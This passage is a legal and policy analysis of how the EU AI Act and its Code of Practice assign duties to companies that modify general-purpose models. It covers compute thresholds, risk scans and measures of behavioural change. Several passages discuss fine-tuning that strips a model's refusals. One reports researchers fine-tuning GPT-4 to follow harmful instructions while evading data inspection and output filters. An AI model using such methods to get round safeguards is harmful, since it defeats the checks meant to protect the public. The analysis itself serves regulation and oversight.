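The first argument for limiting a modifier's Article 55 obligations is that *Recital 109* refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose models, a group that includes providers of systemic-risk models. The recital also opens by calling for obligations to be proportionate to the type of provider. The original provider must already assess its own model, so a second full assessment would partly repeat that work, and the company doing it would know less about the model. Finally, the Commission deleted an explicit statement against the limit from its draft, which a modifier could cite as a change of mind.

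The argument against limiting a modifier's duties to its modification starts with Article 55, which requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate that model. A recital cannot narrow an article's plain terms. The recital's only example is technical documentation, and a company can document the new training separately from the old, but it is harder to separate the risks that way. If the original model contained a lot of chemistry knowledge but refused dangerous requests, and the modification weakened the refusals, the danger comes from the combination. Someone who examined only the new training data might find nothing alarming in it.

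The Commission's argument about foresight supports the same conclusion. If the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such a large modification, the modifier can't rely on that provider's assessment to cover the modified model. This seems the stronger case, and deleting the sentence does little to weaken it, because the Commission did not put a limit in its place.

The two readings would often lead to similar work. Suppose the company trained the model mainly on security research. Under the narrow reading, it would still have to compare the model's behaviour on many subjects before and after that training, because training on one subject can change behaviour on others. Under the broad reading, it would have to cover every systemic risk but could reuse earlier results that still held. The work would differ if the company could not obtain those results. It would then have to test for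 biological risks from scratch under the broad reading, but under the narrow one it could leave to the original provider any risk it had not changed.

### What the Code of Practice would ask

A provider can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter sets out the measures for systemic-risk models. A company that does not sign the Code has to show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's.

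According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models* (2025), the drafters assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They created no separate procedure for modifiers. The chapter mentions them only as outsiders with whom signatories should cooperate and who may report incidents. A modifier that signs therefore takes on the same commitments as a company that trains its own models.

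Its first task is to write a framework that defines levels of risk, the mitigations each level requires and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It must finish this within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Before release, it must also carry out a full assessment covering at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
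- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The evaluations have to show what a capable attacker could do with the model, if necessary by fine-tuning it further. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company that trained its modification for 35 days could spend almost as long testing it. They also expect the company to use independent outside evaluators, unless it searches early and finds none who are qualified.

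The company submits the results to the AI Office in a model report, normally by release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full one.

The Code also sets specific requirements for incident reporting and security. The first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is due within two days of the company learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. Security measures must at least withstand an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

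These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and they end when the company publishes its own model's weights. A company that modifies an open-weight model to be more capable than any other open-weight model therefore has to protect its version until it releases the weights.

#### Using the original model's results

The company may skip parts of an assessment that would duplicate "the model's previous systemic risk assessments", provided these are still appropriate. It is unclear whether these include another provider's assessment of the original model. The rule is meant to avoid needless repetition, which suggests that they should, at least if the company has the full results and can show that they still apply.

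The chapter contains a clearer route through what Samwald and colleagues call a "safe reference model". A provider needs no outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, the reference model with regard to that risk. The reference model can belong to another company, but it must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that its provider reported to the AI Office. The modifier also needs enough insight into the reference model. Under the Code, the modifier is presumed to have this if it has all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights.

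The modified model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no foreseeable new way to cause the harm, and no known difference from the reference model, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A company that has used more than a third of the original compute will rarely be able to show this for every risk, but it might for some. If it trained the model mostly on Polish and Czech legal texts, it could plausibly show that the model had not become better at helping with biological weapons, but it would find it harder to show the same for manipulation in those languages.

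#### Smaller firms

The company's modification takes about 8.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, put less detail in the model report, make one board member responsible for risk oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and with monitoring after release. They still have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

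Each signatory must also decide who inside the company is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment and includes a detailed checklist. It should be most useful to modifiers that have never had to manage systemic risk.

### Information that only the original provider holds

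A modifier that has the model's weights can run most capability tests itself. It can ask the model dangerous questions, give it hacking tasks, inspect its internal calculations, and train away its refusals to see what the model can do without them. A customer that fine-tunes through an API can do much less, because it usually sees only the model's outputs.

Other parts of the assessment depend on records that do not come with the weights. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to have, as appropriate, the relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The original training data shows whether the model was trained on a test's questions, in which case a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. The modifier also needs this data to look for signs that someone tampered with the original training. Without past results and the exact test conditions, the modifier would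 have to retest the original model to tell whether a score has changed since the original provider's assessment.

The documentation that Article 53 requires for companies building on a model fills only part of this gap. The European Commission's list of what it includes covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it, but does not mention the data itself or the results of safety tests. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details. A modifier therefore needs a contract that gives it the rest, and should negotiate one before training, while it can still choose a different model. A company that modifies a freely downloaded model may have nobody to negotiate with. Proposals for joint testing by both companies are meant to solve this problem.

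Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so they may not yet have produced an assessment to share. It is disputed whether a modified version released after August 2025 gets the same extra time. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written before the guidelines, argued that it should, since it would be "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak when the whole original was still exempt. The one-third criterion has largely removed that problem, but the firm also argued that a modifier cannot usefully document changes to an undocumented model, and that objection still applies. Clifford Chance concluded from the guidelines that the rules seem to apply at once when a third party significantly changes an older model, while the original provider can arguably modify it and keep the later deadline. This reading fits the guidelines better,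 because the Commission extends the later deadline to a model's whole lifecycle but counts only changes made by or on behalf of the original provider as part of that lifecycle. A company that modifies an older model should therefore plan to comply from the day it releases its version.

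## The case for a test based on risk or behaviour

Few companies that modify a model will have the duties described above, because few use a third of the original model's training compute. Critics object that this criterion misses cases where a company makes a model much more dangerous with very little compute, but they do not want the duties to apply to every company that fine-tunes a model.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a risk assessment. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. It is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but does not state the Commission's position.

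### Adding a risk scan to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg consider a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, false or harmful output, or biochemical or nuclear harm. They compare three ways of turning this idea into a rule.

Under a purely risk-based approach, any company that fine-tunes a model might count as its provider unless thorough testing shows that the risks have not materially changed. This would catch unexpected effects, but every such company would have to run a rigorous evaluation before release, and many lack the staff or equipment to do so.

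The opposite approach, which Hacker and Holweg attribute to the AI Office, relies on a compute threshold and treats small modifications as insubstantial. Companies can apply it easily, but Hacker and Holweg consider it a technical mistake to assume that a small dataset has small effects. They cite experiments in which minimal fine-tuning greatly changed a model's behaviour. A compute threshold also doesn't cover changes to the system prompt alone, because they use no training compute.

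Hacker and Holweg propose a compute and consequence scanning test. A company becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third compute threshold or if a structured scan of the consequences points to major new risks, unless it produces extensive evidence to the contrary. They accept that a third may seem too high, since very few modifications would reach it, but they think a high threshold is justifiable if a scan always accompanies it.

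They were responding to the April 2025 draft, not the final guidelines. However, they describe the draft's threshold as a third of the original model's compute, the rule the Commission adopted in July, so their test fits the final criterion unchanged. They also approved of the draft's condition on combined compute because it would stop companies from avoiding Article 55 by splitting a model's development between them. The Commission later dropped that condition.

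#### How the scan works

Consequence scanning draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to find out how a product or process could fail before it does. They list the possible failures and rank them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Consequence scanning applies this method by considering everyone the model might affect and how it might affect them.

Engineers in industry commonly score a risk's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 each, then multiply the scores. A company that fine-tunes a model on virology papers might score the risk that the model helps someone make a pathogen at 10, 2 and 7, which gives 140. It might score the risk of wrong citations at 4, 8 and 5, which gives 160.

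A ranking that puts citation errors above pathogens is no use in deciding who must test for systemic risk, so a scan used to decide this would need a separate rule for rare catastrophes. Hacker and Holweg do not prescribe a scoring scheme or a cut-off for a "major" risk.

They do offer a rule for mixed results. A modification is insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, as long as the reduced risks matter most for the model's intended purpose. This rule could overlook a serious danger. If a legal assistant were modified to invent fewer cases and discriminate less, the change might count as insubstantial even if it also made the assistant willing to help with cyberattacks. The rule also requires an intended purpose, which general-purpose models do not have, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out.

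### What the scan would catch

The test gives its clearest results for fine-tuning. Training on well-curated industrial data would not normally make a company a provider, but training on hate speech or on a source known for serious bias would. Hacker and Holweg give the examples of a model that discriminates in housing or car insurance because of skewed demographic data, and a chatbot that produces conspiracy theories more reliably after a company trains it on a few fringe texts. A company that changes a model's weights to disable its refusals would typically become a provider too, however little compute it used.

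Hacker and Holweg are stricter about reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, in which people or another model rate the answers. They would treat the company as a provider unless it shows that the model's risks have stayed stable. In their example, a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to vulnerable users because the people who trained it overlooked psychological warning signs. But companies also use this kind of training to make a model more polite or concise. Requiring all of them to show that risks have stayed stable comes close to the purely risk-based approach that Hacker and Holweg reject as too burdensome.

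Retrieval is harder to fit into the test. Hacker and Holweg contrast a model that retrieves documents from an ordinary corporate archive with one that retrieves them from a nuclear oversight agency. The scan would clear the first and probably flag the second, although neither company has changed the model's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treats everything added to it as part of the system. Under that definition, both companies have changed only a system, so the duties for models would not apply.

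Hacker and Holweg largely accept this. They would treat a company as a model provider because of its retrieval data only if the consequences could be catastrophic, and they note that the Act's rules for high-risk systems would probably cover such cases anyway. Their proposal would therefore lose little without this exception.

Another of their examples shows why serious harm alone is not enough reason to treat a company as a provider. A company connects a model to outdated maintenance manuals, and a worker gets hurt. The evaluations in Article 55 would often find no error, because they would compare the model's answers with those same manuals. Liability for the injury gives the company a better reason to use up-to-date manuals than a duty to test the model would.

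#### General and systemic risk

Hacker and Holweg propose different thresholds for the ordinary duties and those for systemic-risk models. A modifier would fall under Articles 53 and 54 if it significantly changed any risk relevant under the Act. It would also fall under Article 55 only if it significantly changed systemic risk.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on news reports about misconduct at one organisation, and the model then falsely accuses someone who works there. Hacker and Holweg think a scan would have revealed this danger, because the training data contained personal information. They would treat the company as a provider under Articles 53 and 54, but they leave open whether false accusations can be a systemic risk.

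In this case, becoming a provider would require the company to complete the paperwork under Article 53, but not to test whether the model defames people. A scan for general risks would therefore create many new providers without making their models much safer. A scan for systemic risks would do more for safety, because it could lead to testing.

Even then, if the original model was outside the systemic-risk tier, a positive scan would not by itself move the modified version into it.

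Hacker and Holweg propose that a company modifying a model should eventually have duties that depend on how substantial the modification is, rather than all of a provider's duties or none. Companies making substantial modifications would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release. Those making minor ones would only need to analyse the likely consequences internally and document their work. They suggest that the Commission introduce these duties through a delegated act, and that the AI Act be updated to give it that power if necessary.

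### Testing the original and modified models together

Since a modifier often lacks the original provider's test results, Hacker and Holweg propose that the two companies divide the testing. The original provider would test its model under general conditions with standard benchmarks. The modifier would repeat those tests on its own version, look for differences, and add tests for the setting where it will use the model.

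They apply this to a chatbot that discriminates against some people when assessing whether they qualify for car insurance. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its provider is responsible. If only the modified model does, the fine-tuning data is at fault and the modifier is responsible.

This requires cooperation from the original provider, or at least access to the unmodified model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference versions of their models. They consider this feasible because model files are gigabytes to terabytes in size, whereas training datasets are too large and sensitive to upload. A modifier using the repository would still lack the original training data.

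Comparing outputs can also hide the original model's contribution to a danger. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to, and fine-tuning weakens its refusals. The original passes the test and the modified version fails, so only the modifier appears responsible. The comparison is a reasonable way to decide who should have tested the new version, but it does not show that the original provider left a dangerous capability in the model unless the testers also remove the original's refusals and test it again.

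### Whether companies can afford the scan

The scanning test uses a brief check to decide whether a full evaluation is necessary. This is not circular, though it can seem so, as a test of capabilities can. Hacker and Holweg respond to the objection that a scan is only a moderate burden compared with a full evaluation. Small firms that mainly customise existing models could combine it with codes of conduct and template documents. A company that trained a model on its own product manuals might finish the scan in an afternoon.

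This answer works if the danger is visible in the training data or the purpose of the modification, but not for the surprising effects that Hacker and Holweg themselves cite against the compute threshold. If innocuous data can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, a company will not notice the problem by reviewing the data. It would have to test the model, and requiring everyone to do that would bring back the costs of the purely risk-based approach.

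The scan also depends on the company's own judgement. An official can check a compute estimate against hardware records, but two honest companies could disagree about whether the same risk is major, and both would have a reason to conclude that it isn't. Hacker and Holweg do not settle what happens when a company scans carefully, finds nothing and turns out to be wrong. If the test depends on what a competent scan would have found, the company has been a provider in breach of its duties since release.

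The Act does not require a company to check for changes in systemic risk before it becomes a provider. But since the one-third criterion is only part of the Commission's rule, a cautious company has some reason to check now, at least when its training data or purpose is obviously dangerous.

### Measuring changes in capability

Pacchiardi and colleagues ask when a modified model is different enough to count as a new one. They think the question has no objective answer, but they consider the change in behaviour relevant and propose two ways to measure it.

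The first compares the two models' capability profiles. It builds on a companion study by the same team, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, which scores models in four cognitive domains:

- attention and search, meaning the ability to find relevant information;
- comprehension and compositional expression, meaning the ability to understand and express ideas;
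- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, meaning the ability to generalise from examples and instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The scores come from more than 16,000 test questions. A language model uses detailed written criteria to rate how much each question demands of each ability. A model's score in a domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep the domains separate, the method leaves out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 across the domains, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33.

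Pacchiardi and colleagues then add up the changes in the four scores, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If the original model scores O₁ to O₄ and the modified model M₁ to M₄, the distance between them is

d = |O₁ − M₁| + |O₂ − M₂| + |O₃ − M₃| + |O₄ − M₄|

Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. The table applies it to an invented model and four invented modifications.

| Model | Attention | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning | Distance from original |
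|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Trained further on varied text | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Trained on mathematics | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Compressed to run on a phone | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Trained on virology | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Under the L1 distance, small gains in every domain count as much as one large gain in reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider the L∞ distance, which counts only the largest change in any single domain. It would be 1.2 for the model trained on mathematics and 0.3 for the one trained on varied text. They prefer the L1 distance because it takes every domain into account and because successive changes add up.

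For example, suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5, a distance of 0.5. A second company then raises that version's reasoning score by another 0.4 and its comprehension score by 0.2, a distance of 0.6. The final model is 1.1 away from the original, the sum of the two distances. Distances add up this way as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones. This would help regulators track a model that several companies modify in turn, each changing it only a little, though they would still have to decide which company is the provider.

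Because losses count as much as gains, the compressed model is as far from the original as the one trained on mathematics. That makes sense for checking whether the original documentation still describes the model, but less sense for assessing systemic risk, since a model that has become worse at everything is rarely more dangerous.

#### Narrow skills and refusals

The model trained on virology shows the opposite problem. None of the four domains covers knowledge of a particular subject, so a model could learn a lot about pathogens while its profile barely changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a profile is suitable for detecting broad changes but not improvements at only a few specific tasks.

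Such a narrow skill may create systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, as having systemic risk because it could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the systemic-risk marker. A company that gave an existing model a similar skill could raise the same concern without changing the model's general reasoning, although ESM3 itself is not a modified version of another company's model.

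A capability profile also leaves out a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, its scores in all four domains may stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that the risk can change in this way and suggest adding a propensity profile, but leave that for future work. They also say they did not study which modifications would move a model into or out of the systemic-risk tier. Their distance is therefore better suited to deciding when a model needs new documentation under Article 53 than when someone must test it under Article 55.

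### Comparing individual answers

Their second measure compares the two models' answers question by question. Goel and colleagues introduced it in 2025 under the name chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA measures how much they agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

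A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as between two independent models of the same accuracy, and −1 means perfect disagreement. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer. A simpler version uses only the answers the models choose. For questions with k options each, and models that answer a share a and b of them correctly, the simpler version gives

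expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

The first part is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose an original model and its modified version each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 52% of the questions, with both right on 49% and both choosing the same wrong option on 3%. If they actually agree on 88%, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.75. If they agree on only 64%, CAPA is 0.25. A regulator using this measure would treat the modified version as a new model once CAPA fell below some threshold.

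CAPA and the capability profile can give opposite results. In the example with 64% agreement, the two models answer many questions differently. But if they are equally accurate at every level of difficulty, the distance between their capability profiles is zero.

CAPA can also stay high when a model becomes more capable. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 questions are at one high level of difficulty. The original model answers 10 of these correctly and the modified version answers 50, while all their other answers stay the same. The models still agree on 96% of the questions, so CAPA is about 0.91, which suggests that little has changed. But the success rate at that level has risen from 17% to 83%, which could raise the model's capability score by about a full level.

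CAPA can be more useful for narrow changes, because a regulator can choose questions on a particular subject, such as virology, but the regulator has to know in advance which subject to test. The measure also works best with multiple-choice questions and access to the model's answer probabilities. Goel and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a way to apply it to other kinds of questions. CAPA would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a model had become better at cyberattacks, which take many steps and have no list of options.

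Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing capability profiles to comparing individual answers. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of things it can do, and comparing answers across that range would take too many benchmarks to be practical. Profiles also depend less on the tester's choice of benchmarks and better predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

#### The cost of measuring

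They also argue that profiles are efficient, since companies could reuse evaluations they must already carry out to determine whether a model is general-purpose. But the Commission's guidelines do not require the evaluations that Burden and colleagues propose, so a modifier would have to pay for them separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves conclude that measuring behavioural change may be "moderately burdensome".

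Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the difficulty scale against human performance, so that about one person in 100,000 could solve a question at level 5. Checking this directly would require about 100,000 participants, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, already scored above 5. For systemic-risk models, the method would therefore measure changes on the part of the scale with the least human evidence.

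### Linking compute to measured change

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that companies could check an easily measured feature of each modification instead of testing every modified model, if that feature reliably predicted the change in behaviour. Possible features include the compute used, the cost, the amount and variety of the data, and how many parameters the modifier changed.

They propose the following procedure for each method of modification:

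1. Identify the features that describe the method.
2. Design experiments that vary those features systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If one or more features predict the movement well enough, convert a threshold for behavioural change into a threshold for those features.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Researchers could reduce several language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how the models' profiles change. The paper's overview of possible measures lists cost, compute and data as inapplicable to quantisation, so the only predictor left is the strength of the change itself.

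Compute does apply as a measure of fine-tuning, but they expect its relationship to behaviour to vary. Some methods, such as low-rank adaptation, need less compute than others, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. One threshold for all kinds of fine-tuning would therefore be too strict for some methods and too lenient for others. They suggest that regulators begin with the few methods used to make most modified models, such as low-rank adaptation, distillation and quantisation.

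The study proposes these experiments but does not carry them out, so it does not show that a third is the wrong threshold. It does identify the evidence the Commission would need to support its expectation that a model changes significantly at that point. The procedure would also answer the objection about circularity, because researchers would do the testing once and each company would then check only a few numbers. But it would miss changes that the capability profile does not measure. For example, a compute threshold that accurately predicted changes in general reasoning could still miss a modification that removed a model's refusals.

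Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set a threshold for either measure. They regard this as a policy choice and say it may require data they lack on how many modified models each threshold would cover. This is reasonable, since no experiment can determine how much change should make a company responsible. Until someone sets a threshold, though, a company cannot use their method to work out whether it is a provider.

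### Companies' difficulties with the criterion

Endal and colleagues, five compliance professionals writing for artificialintelligenceact.eu, object that the compute threshold misses some changes that use little compute. They also call it impractical, because downstream companies may struggle to measure compute, and find the conditions for becoming a provider too vague.

They suggest two ways to cope. A cautious company treats any adaptation as something that might make it a provider and keeps records of it, even though the Act may not require them. A more pragmatic company assumes it is a provider only if it has clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or has crossed the compute threshold. The second approach is cheaper, but the company may need stronger arguments if an authority challenges it.

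Their two case studies support the complaint about vagueness better than the one about compute. In the first, an IT company sold a platform of GPT-4-based chatbots under a new name. It had added prompts and retrieval but had not trained the model. The company was unsure whether building custom bots under its own brand made it a model provider, and whether the August 2025 deadline applied to it. It concluded that it was not a provider but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. On Hacker and Holweg's view of branding, the new name alone might have made it one.

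The second company, Unique AI, builds tools for banks and insurers on top of existing models, also without changing their weights. It obtained an opinion from a law firm and concluded that the original providers still held the duties for the underlying models.

Neither company had used any training compute, so the one-third criterion was easy to apply to both. Their uncertainty was about the boundary between models and systems and the rules on branding. A test based on risk would not have removed that uncertainty, and under the scanning test they would also have had to consider whether their prompts or retrieved documents created a major risk.

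The consequences of wrongly judging whether a company is a provider have become more serious since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models even before their release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to balance innovation and regulation, because it leaves most fine-tuning outside the provider duties. A small firm can rely on this threshold more easily than on its own opinion that a risk is not major.

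Endal and colleagues call the provider duties manageable, since a modifier mostly has to document its own changes and would often do so for other reasons. But they acknowledge that the requirements for systemic-risk models are more complex, and a mistake about who the provider is has much more serious consequences for those models.

Hacker and Holweg sort common modifications by type and treat some, such as changing the weights to disable refusals, as substantial regardless of compute. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could add a short list of such modifications to its guidelines. This would be more predictable than a scan, since a company would know before training whether it was likely to become a provider, without scanning or benchmarking anything. The list would miss unforeseen dangers, and it would need an exception for researchers who disable refusals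 only to test a model.

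## The case for placing the duties on original developers

The proposals above would change how regulators identify the modifiers that must test their models. One can also argue that modifiers should rarely have this duty, because the original developer can often do the work better and more cheaply. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three options: placing duties on modifiers, requiring original developers to limit or anticipate modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and liability law. They would begin with guidance for everyone and binding duties for original developers only.

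### How modifications raise risk

A modification can add capabilities to a model or weaken its safeguards. A company might train a model to use a web browser, or train it on solutions it generated itself. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most such techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They also cite evidence that training on harmless, widely used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

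Research in 2025 found few verifiable cases in which a modifier had caused concrete harm. It suggests that harm is hard to trace to a modification, and that press reports focus on misuse and rarely on whether somebody had changed the model. The small number of cases is a reason not to rush to regulate thousands of companies, but it is weak evidence that modifications are safe.

### One developer or thousands of modifiers

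Many economists who study law would place the duty on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which they call the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a developer could spend €5 million to remove its model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If it doesn't, 2,000 companies that fine-tune the model might each spend €50,000 testing for it, or €100 million in total.

This reasoning works for dangers that every modified version inherits but is weaker for dangers that a modification creates. If only ten of the 2,000 companies do anything risky, testing those ten companies' models costs €500,000, while the original developer might have to examine all 2,000 to find them. The cost argument therefore counts against a duty on every modifier, but not against a duty on a few well-chosen ones.

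Original developers also tend to have more skill and knowledge. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a model that sometimes repeats personal data from its training set. The developer can change the training or add a filter, while a company that only uses the model can do much less. The App Association made a similar point on behalf of small software developers when the EU AI Office consulted on its draft guidelines. Its *Comments of ACT* (2025) warned that there is no standard way to separate the effects of a modification from the underlying model's behaviour. A company that modifies a model and then finds a dangerous answer may not know whether its changes caused the problem.

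The number of modifiers also makes enforcement difficult. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A 2024 LexisNexis article predicted that the AI Office would be unable to monitor so many companies and would concentrate on the leading providers. It also reports that European companies heard throughout the negotiations that the chapter would apply only to providers such as OpenAI and Mistral. Recital 109, which mentions fine-tuning, was added in the final technical meetings, after the political agreement. This suggests that legislators designed the duties with original developers in mind, although they did then add the recital.

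#### The cost to small firms

Duties on modifiers could also deter useful work. Williams and colleagues expect compliance costs to be hardest on small firms, which might leave the market or ignore the rules. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, argued that a company adjusting a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a large, broadly capable model. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model unless it significantly expands the model's range of tasks or types of input and output.

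These associations were responding to the much stricter April 2025 draft. The final criterion resolves most of their complaint, since the email-filtering company would use far less than a third of the original model's compute. Another industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, warned that the draft's condition on combined compute could make a small firm the provider of a systemic-risk model through a minor change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission later dropped that condition. The deterrence argument now applies mainly to proposals that would widen the duties again.

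Placing every duty on the original developer would not fully protect small firms either. A developer responsible for its customers' changes to a model may forbid those changes. Williams and colleagues fear this would stifle innovation and entrench the largest companies. The App Association also warned that heavy burdens on large developers can harm the small firms that build on their products.

### An economic model of shared duties

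*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study which companies to regulate. In the simplest version of its model, a developer brings a technology to safety level x, and a specialist that adapts it raises the level to y. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety improvement it makes, and the two share revenue that grows with y.

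If they split the revenue equally and all other constants equal 1, their profits are

developer's profit = y/2 − x²

modifier's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The table shows what each then does to maximise its profit.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
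| Modifier must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Modifier must reach 1 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and modifier 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without rules, the developer and the modifier each add 0.25 to the product's safety. If a rule requires only the modifier to ensure that safety reaches 0.49, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the modifier will have to make up the difference. The final product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule, and the modifier loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of their model, there is always some weak rule on the modifier alone that has this effect if both companies receive part of the revenue.

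A strict rule on the modifier alone makes the product safe but leaves the modifier with no profit. Rules on both the modifier and the original developer achieve the same safety, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not reach this result on their own, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the resulting revenue, and neither can rely on the other to keep a promise to invest more.

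The model gives a reason not to move duties from developers to modifiers, but its results also support sharing the duties over leaving them all with the developer. Its main limitation here is that the modifier can only add safety. It therefore doesn't cover a company that removes an AI model's refusals, which is one of the cases that most worry regulators.

### What original developers could do

Williams and colleagues list several duties that regulators could place on original developers:

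- test how modifications could make the model more dangerous, and reduce the risks they find;
- monitor fine-tuning, and withdraw access from customers who train on prohibited material or weaken safeguards;
- restrict large modifications, for example by requiring extra checks above 10% of the original training compute;
- vet customers before letting them modify the model;
- leave a safety margin for the improvements that modifiers are likely to make;
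- tell customers which modifications are unsafe, and prohibit those in the licence.

Companies in other industries already vet their customers. Under EU law, companies that sell certain chemicals used in explosives must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases.

#### Hosted fine-tuning

The case for placing the duties on the original developer is strongest when it runs the fine-tuning service, because it then has control that it would lose by releasing the weights. It holds the weights, can inspect the customer's training data and knows how much compute the job uses. It can run the same automated safety tests on every customer's version, compare the results with those of the original model, and shut down a version that proves dangerous. The extra cost per customer would be small.

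Under the European Commission's guidelines, the original provider could already be responsible for hosted fine-tuning, because control over the weights may help determine who modified the model. The provider's Article 55 duties would then presumably cover the customer's version, however little compute the fine-tuning used. Either company could argue that the customer is the modifier because it chose the data and the purpose, and the provider might do so to avoid the duties. The guidelines don't specify how much these choices matter.

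Even a developer that monitors fine-tuning closely can miss harmful modifications. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API so that it would act on harmful instructions. Their method evaded both inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Closer monitoring might catch more such attempts, but it could mean storing customers' conversations for long periods, which raises privacy concerns.

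Control over a model can also be divided between its developer and a cloud platform. Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock offer models from several developers, who may not see what the platform's customers do. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposed letting the platform and the developer agree by contract which of them is the provider. Regulators would then know which company is the provider, but the stronger party could hand the duties to a company less able to perform them.

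### Capabilities that the developer could not foresee

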